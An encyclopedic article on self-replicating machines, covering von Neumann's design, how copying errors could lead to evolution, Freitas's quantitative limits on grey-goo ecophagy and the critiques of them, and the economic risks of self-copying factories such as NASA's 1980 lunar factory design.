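# Copying errors and evolution in scenarios of runaway self-replicating machines

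## What a self-replicating machine is, and when copying leads to evolution

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, builds a working copy of itself that can do the same. Rigorous theory of such machines dates from the late 1940s. Engineers have mostly valued the idea because one machine sent to a desert, the Moon or another star could grow into a whole industry at little further cost. In scenarios of runaway replication, the machines, which range from microscopic robots to entire factories, go on copying themselves after their makers have lost control, and use up the matter, energy or space on which living things or the human economy depend. The best-known version is grey goo, the name that the nanotechnology writer K. Eric Drexler gave in 1986 to uncontrolled replicators that displace or consume the living world.

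Much of the disagreement about these scenarios concerns copying errors. An error may have no effect, ruin the machine that carries it, or change how that machine behaves. Whether errors would make a runaway population more or less dangerous depends on how the machines copy themselves and which errors they pass on to their copies.

### Growth by doubling

Call the time that one machine needs to build one copy its replication time, T. If parent and copy both go on building, the number of machines doubles in every interval T, so that N₀ machines become

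N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

after a time t. Ten doublings turn one machine into about a thousand, twenty into a million, thirty into a billion. With a replication time of one day, a single machine becomes a billion within a month. With 500 years, the figure that the biologist Axel Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, assumed for a probe that copies itself at other stars, thirty doublings take 15,000 years, which is still very short beside the age of the galaxy.

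The formula holds only while parents keep copying and supplies last. If every machine built one copy and then stopped, only the newest would be working at any time, and the total would rise by one per replication time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes that even slow breeders such as elephants would multiply geometrically if food, nesting sites, predators, disease and climate did not check them. Energy, raw materials and breakdowns would similarly limit replicators.

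### Von Neumann's scheme

It is not obvious that a machine can copy itself at all. A machine that builds another needs a complete description of what it is to build. If it is to build itself, the description would seem to need a description of the description, and so on without end. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of 1948, found a way round this. He imagined a machine in a reservoir where simple parts of about a dozen kinds float in large numbers. The machine has four components:

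- a constructor, which reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts;
- a copier, which duplicates any description without acting on it;
- a controller, which switches the constructor and the copier on in the right order;
- a blueprint, itself a structure of parts, which describes the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The controller starts the constructor, which reads the blueprint and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. These parts form a body that lacks only a blueprint. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the blueprint. Finally, the controller inserts the duplicate into the new body and releases the new machine, which has everything its parent had. In lectures in 1949, von Neumann had the copier run first, which produces the same result.

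The machine avoids the endless regress by using its blueprint twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy. The blueprint describes only the machine's body. It doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier duplicates its marks one by one without interpreting them. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, compares the design to a Lego kit that can read, follow and copy its own manual, which is also made of Lego.

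Von Neumann compared the blueprint to a gene, five years before Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA, and he took the duplication of the blueprint to be the fundamental act of reproduction. The parallel has held up well. Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, matches the constructor to the ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, and the copier to RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies genetic text. (The enzyme that duplicates DNA for the next generation is a different one, DNA polymerase, but the division of labour is the same.)

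Lano also simulated the scheme as a mechanical system. It has six types of small machine, all made from five types of basic block, some of which can push, glue or sort other blocks. Two of the machines make up the copier. One forms sticks out of simple blocks, and the other arranges the sticks into a duplicate of the instruction tape. The other four make up the constructor, which sorts incoming blocks, loads them onto carriers, matches each carrier by its shape to the next code on the tape, and assembles the resulting stream of blocks into a machine. No part of the system needs anything like a mind, but it does need favorable conditions. The simulation supplies as many finished blocks as the machines can use, omits gravity and viscosity, and assumes that glued structures never break.

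Von Neumann's own design makes similarly generous assumptions. *From Idea to Reality* points out that it deals with neither fuel nor energy and cannot maintain itself against damage from outside. Before his death in 1957, von Neumann worked out only one version in detail, on an abstract grid of squares. A single machine with its blueprint needed some 200,000 squares, and the first computer implementation, with some simplifications, came about forty years later. The design shows that self-replication is logically possible, but a replicator loose in a forest or on an asteroid would also have to find energy, make its own parts from whatever lay around it, and repair itself.

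### Why a change in the blueprint lasts

Because the blueprint is both followed and copied, it also determines which mistakes persist in a lineage, meaning a machine and all the copies descended from it. If an accident bends a strut in the constructor, the machine may build badly or stop building, but its blueprint still specifies a straight strut, and any copy it builds correctly will have one. If the accident instead alters the blueprint, the constructor builds the altered design and the copier copies the altered text, so the change appears in every later copy.

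Most such changes do harm. Von Neumann expected them to be usually lethal, because most of a minimal blueprint describes machinery needed for copying. He also noted that a blueprint can describe an extra device, which the machine builds in addition to copying itself. A change to that part of the blueprint leaves the constructor, copier and controller intact, so the mutant continues to reproduce, but with a modified device. Changing a device that is only a by-product doesn't affect how fast the lineage grows, but changing one that powers the machine, such as a solar collector, can speed up or slow down copying.

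Beyond faithful copying, von Neumann wanted to explain how machines could produce machines more complex than themselves. A machine tool is generally more complicated than the things it makes, yet living things have had descendants far more elaborate than their ancestors. His answer was that complexity tends to decline from maker to product only when the maker is below some minimum level of complexity. A constructor that can follow any description can build things larger and more complicated than itself, because the additional complexity is in the instructions, which can be lengthened without changing the constructor. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson, whom *From Idea to Reality* quotes, applied this idea to biology, saying that evolution can repeatedly extend the genetic instructions without redesigning the basic machinery that reads them.

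This argument removes only a logical barrier to machine evolution. It includes no estimate of how often a random change would improve a blueprint.

### The conditions for evolution

Copying by itself does not produce evolution. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers perhaps the most cited summary of the subject. Put in terms of machines, they are:

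- variation: the machines in a population differ from one another;
- differences in copying success: in given surroundings, some kinds of machine copy faster or survive better than others;
- inheritance: machines that copy well have copies that also copy well.

When all three conditions hold, some variants grow at the expense of others, which is what selection means. Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance, only a correlation between parents and offspring. He applied the conditions to molecules as well as animals, and nothing in them excludes machines. A lineage of exact copies has no variation, so it can multiply enormously without evolving.

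Philosophers have found exceptions to the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes populations that satisfy it and yet stay at a stable mixture of types. It also reports a case from Godfrey-Smith in which one of two variants spreads because it reproduces in half the time, even though both leave the same number of offspring. This case is important for replicators because they may differ mainly in how fast they copy themselves.

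A small advantage is enough, given time. Take a population that stays at 1,000 machines because materials allow no more, so that each new machine replaces one that has worn out. One machine carries a variant blueprint that copies 5 per cent faster, and in each generation the variant leaves 1.05 successors for every one that an original leaves. After n generations

variants ÷ originals = (1 ÷ 999) × 1.05^n

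The variants make up about 1 per cent of the population after 50 generations, nearly 12 per cent after 100, 60 per cent after 150 and more than 94 per cent after 200. But a lone variant may by chance break before it has copied itself. In a simple model where machines copy and fail at random, a single variant with this advantage takes over only about once in 21 trials. Variants with larger advantages spread much faster. Lewontin cites the evening primrose, where pollen carrying one version of a gene has a 2.7 to 1 advantage over pollen carrying the other. If nothing opposes this advantage, the inferior version falls to a tenth of its frequency in 2.3 generations. By the same formula, an advantage of 5 per cent would take 47 generations to do this.

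Lewontin observed that selection occurs even without scarcity, as when two strains of bacteria with different division times grow in more broth than they can use. In a population explosion, however, a slight advantage has little time to change the mix of machines. If a variant completes 1.05 doublings while the original completes one, the ratio of variants to originals rises by only 3.5 per cent per doubling, and the variant needs about 199 doublings to go from one machine in a thousand to one in two. By then the population would have grown by a factor of roughly 10^60, but Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. A modest improvement can therefore take over a long-lived population with steady turnover, but its share would barely increase in a short outbreak that ends when the materials run out.

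Lewontin describes an experiment in which selection acted on copying errors in something far simpler than an organism. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme in a test tube and added RNA, a chain molecule akin to DNA, as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and some of the mistaken copies replicated faster than the original and came to dominate the mixture. One mutant resisted a substance that slows copying. With the substance present, the original doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0, so from equal starting numbers the mutant would outnumber the original by a factor of about 40,000 within an hour. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. An error that helps in one environment may therefore give no advantage in another.

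Selection for faster copying need not lead to anything more complicated, either. Nils Aall Barricelli, who began the first computer experiments on artificial evolution in 1953, had started with numbers on squared paper. A number n copied itself into the square n places away, to the right or left depending on its sign. When two numbers landed on the same square, a different number replaced them as a mutation. The population adapted and then settled down. Barricelli wrote that however many mutations occurred, the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". According to *From Idea to Reality*, he got further when he changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another one nearby. Cooperating clusters then formed, and one dominant type succeeded another over thousands of generations. Contests between these types convinced him that evolution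 had improved their ability to survive. Both worlds had copying and inherited mutation, but they differed in evolvability, which is how readily random changes yield variants that still work and sometimes work better.

### Blueprint errors and manufacturing errors

Two kinds of copying error have different consequences. A blueprint error, or mutation, is a change in the stored description, and it passes to every later copy. A manufacturing error is a flaw in a built part while the blueprint stays intact. Kowald notes that such flaws ordinarily come from the limited precision of cutting, screwing, weighing, soldering and welding. A manufacturing error can still reach the next generation if the flawed part belongs to the machinery that builds the next machine. It can also cause blueprint errors if the flawed part is in the device that copies the blueprint.

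Biologists have studied this problem in cells. Ribosomes build proteins and are partly made of protein themselves, so a faulty ribosome may help build ribosomes with still more faults. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that such errors could compound until protein production collapsed, which became known as the error catastrophe. According to later mathematical models that Kowald summarises, this happens only if accuracy is below a critical level. Living cells normally operate above that level, where the error rate settles at a steady value. Kowald proposes that self-replicating probes would operate below it.

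In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen described an error threshold, the rate of blueprint errors above which selection can no longer preserve a blueprint because mutation spoils good copies faster than they can outreproduce the faulty ones. A lineage could cross this threshold even if its workshops built every part perfectly, and it could suffer Orgel's catastrophe without any errors in its blueprint.

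An error of either kind can have four outcomes, and the main views on runaway replicators differ over which of them is typical:

- It has no effect, because the part has slack or the altered stretch of blueprint does nothing. The machines then remain identical for practical purposes, and any danger comes from their numbers alone.
- It produces a dead copy, one that cannot reproduce. Engineers who want replicators that cannot evolve try to make this the result of every blueprint error.
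- It starts a gradual decline, in which each generation works a little worse or copies a little more slowly than the one before, until the lineage stops. Kowald expects this of interstellar probes.
- It produces a successful variant, which copies faster or survives better than its parent and founds a lineage that competes with the original.

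## The view that identical copies are dangerous enough: grey goo

Drexler introduced grey goo in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about assemblers, hypothetical microscopic machines that would build things by placing atoms or molecules one at a time. An assembler with instructions for building itself would be a replicator. Drexler assumed a replicator of a billion atoms that places a million atoms per second (passage reprinted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as quickly as a bacterium under good conditions. One such machine in a bottle of suitable chemicals would become more than 68 billion within ten hours, if the chemicals lasted.

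Grey goo requires machines that live off nature, because a machine that depends on a bottle of chemicals cannot get far outside it. Drexler imagined that artificial "plants" with solar collectors no better than those of the 1980s could crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible leaves. He also imagined artificial "bacteria" that could digest almost anything, spread on the wind like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He thought such machines could easily be too tough, small and fast-spreading to stop, at least if nobody had prepared for them.

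The machines need not be grey or gooey. Drexler chose the name to emphasize that machines could wipe out all life and still be less interesting than one common weed. He wrote that they might be "superior in an evolutionary sense" without being valuable. Here, "superior" means only that they compete successfully for energy and materials.

In this scenario, the machines can displace living things even if they all carry the same blueprint. They don't need to mutate or think, because the first machine to escape can already feed itself, spread and copy itself, and so can every later machine. In Lewontin's terms, the variation that matters is the difference between the machines and the organisms they compete with, and it exists on the day of release.

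The first machine must then have every ability that the catastrophe calls for. Freitas and Merkle quote an analysis by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research and advocacy group, which counts five: moving about, a shell that keeps out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light, a complete blueprint with computers to interpret it, a metabolism that breaks random chemicals down into simple ones, and the machinery to build with them. The Center concluded that work on molecular manufacturing carries no risk of creating grey goo by accident. But if somebody had built such a machine on purpose, it could still escape by accident, and Drexler's scenario needs no more than that. (By 2004, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler held that large-scale molecular manufacturing had no need of self-replicating machines.)

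### Growth without limits

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, made a first systematic attempt to quantify the scenario. He called it ecophagy, the consumption of an ecosystem by replicators, and began by estimating the size of the smallest machine that might be capable of it. Drexler had designed a molecular arm of 4 million atoms that could place about a million atoms or small molecules per second. Freitas estimated that a replicator with two such arms and a simple computer would need at least 70 million atoms. It would weigh about 1.7 × 10^-18 kg, roughly as much as the smallest cells that can live independently. He estimated that it would take at least 100 seconds to replicate, about a tenth of the time the fastest bacteria take.

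He expected such machines to consume living things rather than rock, because ordinary rock contains little carbon and almost no usable energy, while living matter supplies both. He estimated that living things contain 1.1 × 10^15 kg of carbon. Assuming that carbon makes up 23 per cent of their weight, he calculated that there are about 5 × 10^15 kg of living matter, which could become at most 1.2 × 10^15 kg of machines made mainly of carbon.

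Freitas used a slightly different growth formula from the doubling rule. If M₀ is the starting mass and τ the replication time, the mass after a time t is

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

so the time to reach the final mass is

t = 100 s × ln(1.2 × 10^15 ÷ 1.7 × 10^-18) ≈ 7,600 s

or a little over two hours. The formula assumes that each finished part of a new machine starts work before the rest is complete. If machines begin copying only when they are whole, which Freitas considered more practical, the same growth takes 109 doublings, or about three hours. Both figures leave out everything that might slow the machines down.

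### Distance and scarce elements

A population cannot spread faster than its members travel. Freitas assumed a top speed of 10 metres per second, which is roughly the average wind speed and close to the fastest a microscopic flyer could go under its own power. The far side of the Earth is 20,000 km away, so machines from a single release site would need more than three weeks to reach it. This time falls with the square root of the number of sites. A hundred evenly spaced sites would reduce it to about three days, and a million to 40 minutes.

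Freitas concluded that distance alone does not rule out very fast conversion. If the machines spread from a single leak, however, distance would lengthen the conversion from hours to weeks. Growth would also be slower than in the formula, because machines in the interior would run out of living matter and only those near the edge could keep copying.

A shortage of some elements would slow the copying. The diamond-like machine parts designed on paper by 2000 contained between 3.65 and 7.98 per cent sulphur by weight. The human body, which Freitas used as a stand-in for living matter, contains 0.197 per cent, and the Earth's crust even less. A machine would have to process up to 41 times its own weight of living matter to collect enough sulphur. Its replication time could therefore rise from 100 seconds to more than an hour, and the two hours of unrestricted growth would become about three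 and a half days. Phytoplankton in the open ocean face a similar shortage of iron.

The sulphur limit applies to particular designs. One part Freitas examined was already 91 per cent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and he thought it at least theoretically possible to build replicators almost entirely from these four elements. Atmospheric oxygen would not run short either, since burning all living matter would use only 0.5 per cent of it.

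### Waste heat

Freitas considered waste heat a tighter limit than distance or materials. Drexler had estimated that ordinary methods of molecular construction, with no special effort to save energy, would give off about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat per kilogram of product, compared with 19 MJ from burning a kilogram of wood.

To find out how quickly the machines could work without overheating the planet, Freitas treated the Earth as a ball that loses heat only by radiation. Such a ball radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature T, and its temperature is steady when it radiates as much power as it receives. It receives 1.75 × 10^17 watts from the Sun and P watts from the replicators, so

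P + 1.75 × 10^17 = 2.8 × 10^7 × T^4

where the number in front of T^4 combines the Earth's surface area, a physical constant and the assumption that the surface radiates almost as well as soot. Without replicators, T comes to 281 kelvins, or 8 °C. The real Earth is warmer because of the greenhouse effect, which the calculation ignores. At 285 kelvins, four degrees warmer, the ball radiates about 10^16 watts more. The replicators can therefore give off no more than 10^16 watts, around a thousand times the power that humanity generated in 2000.

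Freitas chose four degrees as roughly the warming that climatologists would notice at once. His calculation allows for 5 × 10^23 joules of heat, which is 100 MJ for each of the 5 × 10^15 kg of living matter. At the permitted rate this takes

5 × 10^23 J ÷ 10^16 W = 5 × 10^7 s ≈ 19 months

which he rounded to 20. Machines that work faster make the planet hotter, and machines that waste less energy can work faster at the same temperature. The table gives the shortest times that Freitas calculated for the last doubling of the population, converted from seconds. At 373 kelvins water boils, which could deprive the machines of any chemistry that takes place in solution.

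| Heat per kilogram | Earth at 285 K (12 °C) | Earth at 300 K (27 °C) | Earth at 373 K (100 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 19 months | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 8 weeks | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |

The limit has no effect until the population is large. With a replication time of 100 seconds and a permitted temperature of 300 kelvins, the machines could in theory grow freely to 5 × 10^10 kg, about 0.001 per cent of all living matter, in less than two hours. After that the total heat output cannot rise, so the population can only grow by a constant amount per second, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas put the total time at about seven months, about half of which is taken up by the last of the 17 remaining doublings.

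Freitas's estimates of 20 months for the cooler case and seven months for the hotter one are not quite comparable. He doubled the time for the last step only in the hotter case, although in both he had already counted the heat from all the living matter. Without the doubling, the hotter case takes a little under four months.

A larger discrepancy is in the mass. Drexler's 100 MJ is for each kilogram of finished machine, but Freitas's heat calculation used more than four times the 1.2 × 10^15 kg he had estimated for the finished machines. With the smaller mass, the heat comes to 1.2 × 10^23 joules and the time falls from 20 months to less than five. His estimate of the energy in living matter supports the shorter time. Burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10^23 joules, so machines powered by it could not give off five times as much. Using sunlight as well would not add to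 the heat, because the heat balance already includes all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

More recent measurements of the biosphere reduce the time further. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), a census of all kingdoms of life, gives a total of about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or 5.5 × 10^14 kg, half of Freitas's figure. Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *Distribution of biomass on the planet* still uses this as the reference value and attributes nearly 80 per cent of it to plants. Estimates of the carbon in living trees, the largest component, agree reasonably well. *The global distribution and drivers of wood density* gives 374 billion tonnes, and earlier studies ranged from 354 to 445 billion.

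Halving the biosphere's mass hardly shortens the two hours that unrestricted growth would take, because the machines would need only one fewer doubling. If heat limits growth, however, the time is proportional to the mass. With 5.5 × 10^14 kg of finished machines, 100 MJ/kg and four degrees of warming, conversion would take about two months.

### Grey dust

Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined appeared to allow early detection and therefore an effective response. His "grey dust" scenario, which is useful for checking this conclusion, involves machines that float in the air, build themselves from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen they find there, and run on sunlight. Enough of them would block out the Sun.

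Ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds, so each machine would need a shield. Freitas calculated that the smallest practical machine would have a radius of about 275 billionths of a metre and a replication time of about 2,750 seconds. Instruments could detect a 1 per cent loss of sunlight, which the population would cause after 1.85 days. After 2.0 days the combined shadow of the machines would cover the whole Earth. The time between the two points is

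2,750 s × ln(100) ≈ 12,700 s ≈ 3.5 hours.

The warning time grows only with the logarithm of the instruments' sensitivity. Freitas suggested that better dust monitors might detect a population a hundred-millionth of the full size. These monitors would be a million times as sensitive, but would extend the warning only to about 14 hours.

He proposed clearing the air with a fleet of non-replicating robots, launched from a million sites around the world, that would drag fine nets through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. A single sweep would take longer than either warning would allow, though he noted that vastly more netting could shorten it to about 15 minutes. He added that growth stops accelerating once the sky is dark, because the machines shade one another. They would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air, so the fleet could catch up with them. Even so, the sky could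 go dark before the fleet had finished, and the fleet would have to be built beforehand.

The 3.5-hour estimate could be too short or too long. Freitas left out travel time, and dust from a single leak would take weeks to spread around the world. But he also assumed that one broken bond disables a machine, which could make the estimate too long. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this assumption in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He argued that it is cautious for showing that such machines can work at all, but not for estimating how fast they could multiply. He would have tried the calculation with a thousand or ten thousand broken bonds. Machines that tolerate more damage need less shielding, so they can be smaller and copy themselves faster.

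Freitas found that two other kinds of self-replicating machine would give more warning. Machines on the seabed could use the carbon in methane deposits and dissolved carbon dioxide, which together hold far more carbon than living things do. Their heat would be detectable once they weighed some 20,000 tonnes in total, less than a billionth of the carbon they could use. Machines that built themselves from rock would depend mainly on sunlight for energy. Even if they covered all the land, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere.

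### Finney's criticisms

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, replied to Freitas on a mailing list within weeks. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) praised Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but did not think the numbers supported Freitas's confidence.

Finney first objected to the 20-month estimate. Replicators would take that long only if they slowed their copying to avoid warming the planet noticeably, and he found it absurd to suppose that nobody would notice them in any other way. People would notice the loss of New York even if the global temperature had risen by less than four degrees. Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, agreed in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury 2000). He wrote that the purpose was to set limits, and that later studies could deal separately with replicators that make no attempt to hide.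 A machine that copies itself as fast as it can would not limit the warming to four degrees, so the 20-month estimate does not predict how long an accident would take.

Finney also questioned the figure of 100 MJ/kg. By Freitas's own figures, green plants give off only 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they take up, and Drexler believed 0.1 MJ/kg might be possible in theory. At 10 MJ/kg, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Bradbury replied that he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient. Living cells move most molecules by diffusion, which produces little heat but is slow, and a machine that grows faster than they do would probably have to move materials in more wasteful ways. He also expected early replicators to be less efficient than organisms, which have had billions of years to improve.

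Bradbury's argument casts doubt on the bottom row of the table, where conversion takes minutes or hours. It is weaker against 10 MJ/kg, which is a hundred times Drexler's theoretical minimum and about a quarter of the figure for plants. The true energy per kilogram is uncertain because no working replicator exists, and the time limit is directly proportional to it.

Another problem is that the heat limit applies to converting the whole biosphere, and living things could die much earlier. In a later message, Finney considered a population spread around the world that gives off enough heat to warm the Earth by four degrees. He calculated that six or seven more doublings would bring the Earth to the boiling point of water, though the same calculation with less rounding gives about five. With a replication time of 100 seconds, either number of doublings would take roughly ten minutes.

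The temperature would not rise that quickly. If the heat went mainly into living matter and the machines touching it, as Freitas expected, his figure for their heat capacity implies that both would take more than an hour to reach boiling point. But by then the machines would have converted less than 1 per cent of the biosphere. The planet would already be dead when such a widespread population went through its slow final doublings.

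Peter McCluskey reached a similar conclusion without supposing that the whole planet overheats. In *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, McCluskey (2000) pointed out that replicators need not convert most of what they destroy. They might turn 10 per cent of the local living matter into copies of themselves and cut up and store the rest. The destruction could then spread about ten times as fast as the heat limit suggests. McCluskey argued that a proper limit would start from the least energy needed to kill living things, which Freitas did not calculate.

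### Detection and defence

Both critics thought Freitas had treated detection as the hard part of the problem. McCluskey mentioned AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as cases where early detection is not enough to prevent great harm. The most elaborate defence in Freitas's paper was a system of about 10^21 microscopic robots that would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney considered this among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the replicators it was meant to stop were supposed to be less efficient than green plants. He wrote that by the time anyone could build such a system, grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over.

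Bradbury answered that the paper assumed attackers and defenders with similar technology, and that a defence could start with much simpler equipment. Machines that convert living matter change the heat and gases around them. In a second reply, he added that an accidental release begins at a single point, where satellites passing over every few hours or days could spot it. Large parts of the Earth, such as deserts and polar regions, have too little living matter or energy for rapid growth, so he expected outbreaks to form local hot spots. He suggested adding a network of small air and water analysers, which could detect changes well below Freitas's four degrees.

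This argument for early detection is reasonable if the release is accidental. A leak from one laboratory has a definite location and spreads no faster than its machines can travel. An accident is much less likely to start with Finney's widespread population. But Bradbury conceded that Freitas did not address how to respond. Bradbury's own suggestions included barriers of radioactive waste and, as a last resort, nuclear weapons.

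Freitas's limits on heat, distance and materials apply whether or not anyone responds. Under his assumptions, the machines could not convert the whole biosphere in two hours, but they would still finish later if nobody responded. Bradbury likewise wrote that having 20 months instead of seven would make little difference if people had prepared defences, and would not save them if they had not taken the threat seriously.

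Without human help, only regrowth could protect the biosphere, and it would work only against very slow replicators. Freitas estimated that living things can replace between 0.4 and 10 per cent of their total mass per year, so replicators that consumed biomass more slowly than this might never deplete it.

The other limits could help indirectly by ending exponential growth. A fixed number of defenders has little chance against a population that doubles every few minutes, but it may catch up with one that adds a constant amount each day. The defenders would still have to be ready in time and work faster than the replicators spread. Freitas wrote that the most important limit on ecophagy is people's determination and readiness to stop it. His conclusion that an effective defence is feasible therefore depends on machines nobody has built.

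### Freitas's policy proposals

Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on artificial life experiments in non-biological hardware, by which he meant work on replicators that forage for themselves. He exempted software simulations and biological research. Manufacturers could use safer designs, such as machines that copy themselves only while they receive instructions from outside. He also called for continuous infrared satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface and a long-term research programme on countermeasures, which would eventually include sampling land, sea and air for microscopic robots. According to Edge, an online magazine, the paper went to the US officials responsible for President Clinton's nanotechnology initiative.

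Yudkowsky, who agreed with nearly all of Finney's criticisms, considered the call for a moratorium premature. He feared that it would attract publicity and lead to a ban on all nanotechnology. He preferred voluntary guidelines from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation he was associated with. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whose warnings about new technologies had helped to start the debate, objected to the defences. Freitas and Merkle report that he called a protective shield of nanomachines "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone deploying it.

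Freitas and Merkle replied that a ban on the whole field would fail and would mainly hold back responsible groups, leaving them with no defences against replicators that others had built. They supported banning only the most dangerous machines and regulating the rest according to risk. They compared this to the regulation of fireworks, which range from flares that anyone may buy to explosives that only specialists may handle.

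### Whether the machines could copy themselves at all

The grey goo scenario requires machines that build copies well enough for replication to continue, even if their blueprint never changes. In his 2000 paper, Freitas noted that heat makes this harder. One type of microscopic force sensor would give a wrong reading 0.2 per cent of the time at 300 kelvins, 3 per cent at 500 and 16 per cent at 1,000. He gave this as a reason to doubt replication times as short as one second, since faster arms produce more heat.

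Freitas later suspected that room temperature might already be too hot. *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”* described calculations in which the reactions for building diamond structures appeared extremely reliable at about 80 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, several critical steps seemed to have competing reactions that could put an atom in the wrong place. Later atoms depend on earlier ones, so one misplaced atom can ruin the whole product. A finished machine can carry spare parts in case some fail, but a microscopic replicator has no room for several production lines or for checks after each step. With enough of these errors, it would never complete a copy.

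Freitas offered this as a possibility and asked for money to study it. It would apply only to machines that build with diamond, since bacteria copy themselves at room temperature with a different chemistry. It would also depend on the machine's size. Freitas noted that a desktop factory could contain a small refrigerator, carry out the delicate steps in the cold, and assemble the resulting blocks at room temperature.

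## The view that the danger lies in self-copying factories

A replicator could be as large as an industrial system of mines, furnaces and workshops that together build another such system. It would not need living tissue as raw material, but it could take the land, energy and minerals that people and other living things need. It could also disrupt economies even while working exactly as its owners intended.

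### Dyson's egg machine and Dick's "Autofac"

In *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, the text of a 1972 lecture, Dyson (2002) expected engineers of the twenty-first century to build machines that multiply and specialise as skilfully as the cells of a bird. Someone would build and program a single "egg machine", and its descendants would grow into an industrial complex that could do economic work on any scale, from building cities to raising chickens.

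Dyson thought this technology could free rich and poor nations from economic scarcity, but that if people used it unwisely, it offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". He did not describe the disaster, but he assumed that the programs would always remain under human control, so he presumably had in mind bad instructions rather than machines escaping control. He expected people to restrict the machines on Earth to protect the environment, even if that was less efficient. For example, corals and oysters might collect minerals from the sea more quietly than machines. The machines could multiply freely on the Moon, on Mars and among the asteroids, using sunlight and rock.

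In his story "Autofac", published in the magazine *Galaxy* in November 1955, Philip K. Dick had already imagined how control might fail. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* counts the story among the earliest science fiction about self-replication. In the extracts that Freitas and Merkle reprint, a five-year war has ended, but the survivors cannot get this news to the automatic factories, which go on expanding. The factories have used up half a dozen basic minerals, and their search teams scour the country for the last scraps.

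The factories in these extracts are still following their wartime instructions, and nothing they do depends on a copying error. The instructions include no stopping point, and the factories' owners can no longer change them. When one character asks whether some rule limits the expansion, another replies that each factory must stay within its own area, but the network as a whole has no boundary. Limiting the size of each machine therefore gives no protection if the number of machines can grow.

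### Economic harm without a runaway

Self-copying factories could do harm even if nobody lost control of them. Chris Phoenix and Drexler have pointed out that exponential manufacturing, in which production systems build more production systems, could upset economies and the balance of power without a runaway. Treder and Phoenix's *Small Machines, Big Choices* lists severe economic and social disruption among the dangers of molecular manufacturing, along with a fast arms race that leads to global war. An essay in the Foresight Institute's archives describes how such a crisis might develop. New weapons would threaten older ones, including nuclear arsenals, and governments would have less time to decide how to respond. Economic upheaval and disputes over resources would add to the pressure to rearm.

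Doubling makes a short lead very valuable. Suppose two countries own identical factories that double in number every year, but one country starts five years after the other. While both keep doubling, the first will have 2^5 = 32 times the capacity of the second. The latecomer can catch up only if the leader's growth slows first, and by then the leader may have taken the best sites.

Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study, predicted that nations without replicating factories would fear a widening gap between haves and have-nots. They added that people in general might come to see the machines as competitors for scarce energy and materials, even if the machines gave back more than they used. Dyson's hope that rich and poor would benefit alike thus depends on who owns the first machines and whether the owners share them.

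The same volume raises a difficulty that would not arise with grey goo. It challenges the assumption, often made, that people can always pull the plug on a machine, by asking whether anyone could unplug all the computers in use in 1980, or the US social security system. A society that lives on what its factories produce may have a working off switch but be unable to use it without losing the goods it depends on.

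### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980, one team in the ten-week study designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a 100-ton "seed" that would land with its own robots. Some robots would pave a circular platform by melting lunar soil with focused sunlight, and others would mine the surrounding ground. Chemical plants would extract the elements, workshops would cast parts and finish them with lasers, and more robots would assemble the parts under a canopy of solar cells. The seed would be 120 metres across and take a year to set up. It would then make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough to replicate itself in one year. A complete description of the seed would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes.

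How fast the factories multiply depends on whether they help one another. If each builds only its own copy, the number doubles every year after the first. The total output would be about 51,000 tons a year after ten years and 13 million after 18. Freitas and Zachary also considered factories that all work together on the next one. A single factory needs a year to build a copy, two need half a year and three need a third, so the time to build N factories is

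T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years

In this case output reaches roughly a million tons a year after ten years and 4 billion after 18, about humanity's entire industrial output at the time. The formula assumes that a thousand factories can build the next one a thousand times as fast as one factory, however far apart they are. This assumption raises the final figure by a factor of about 300.

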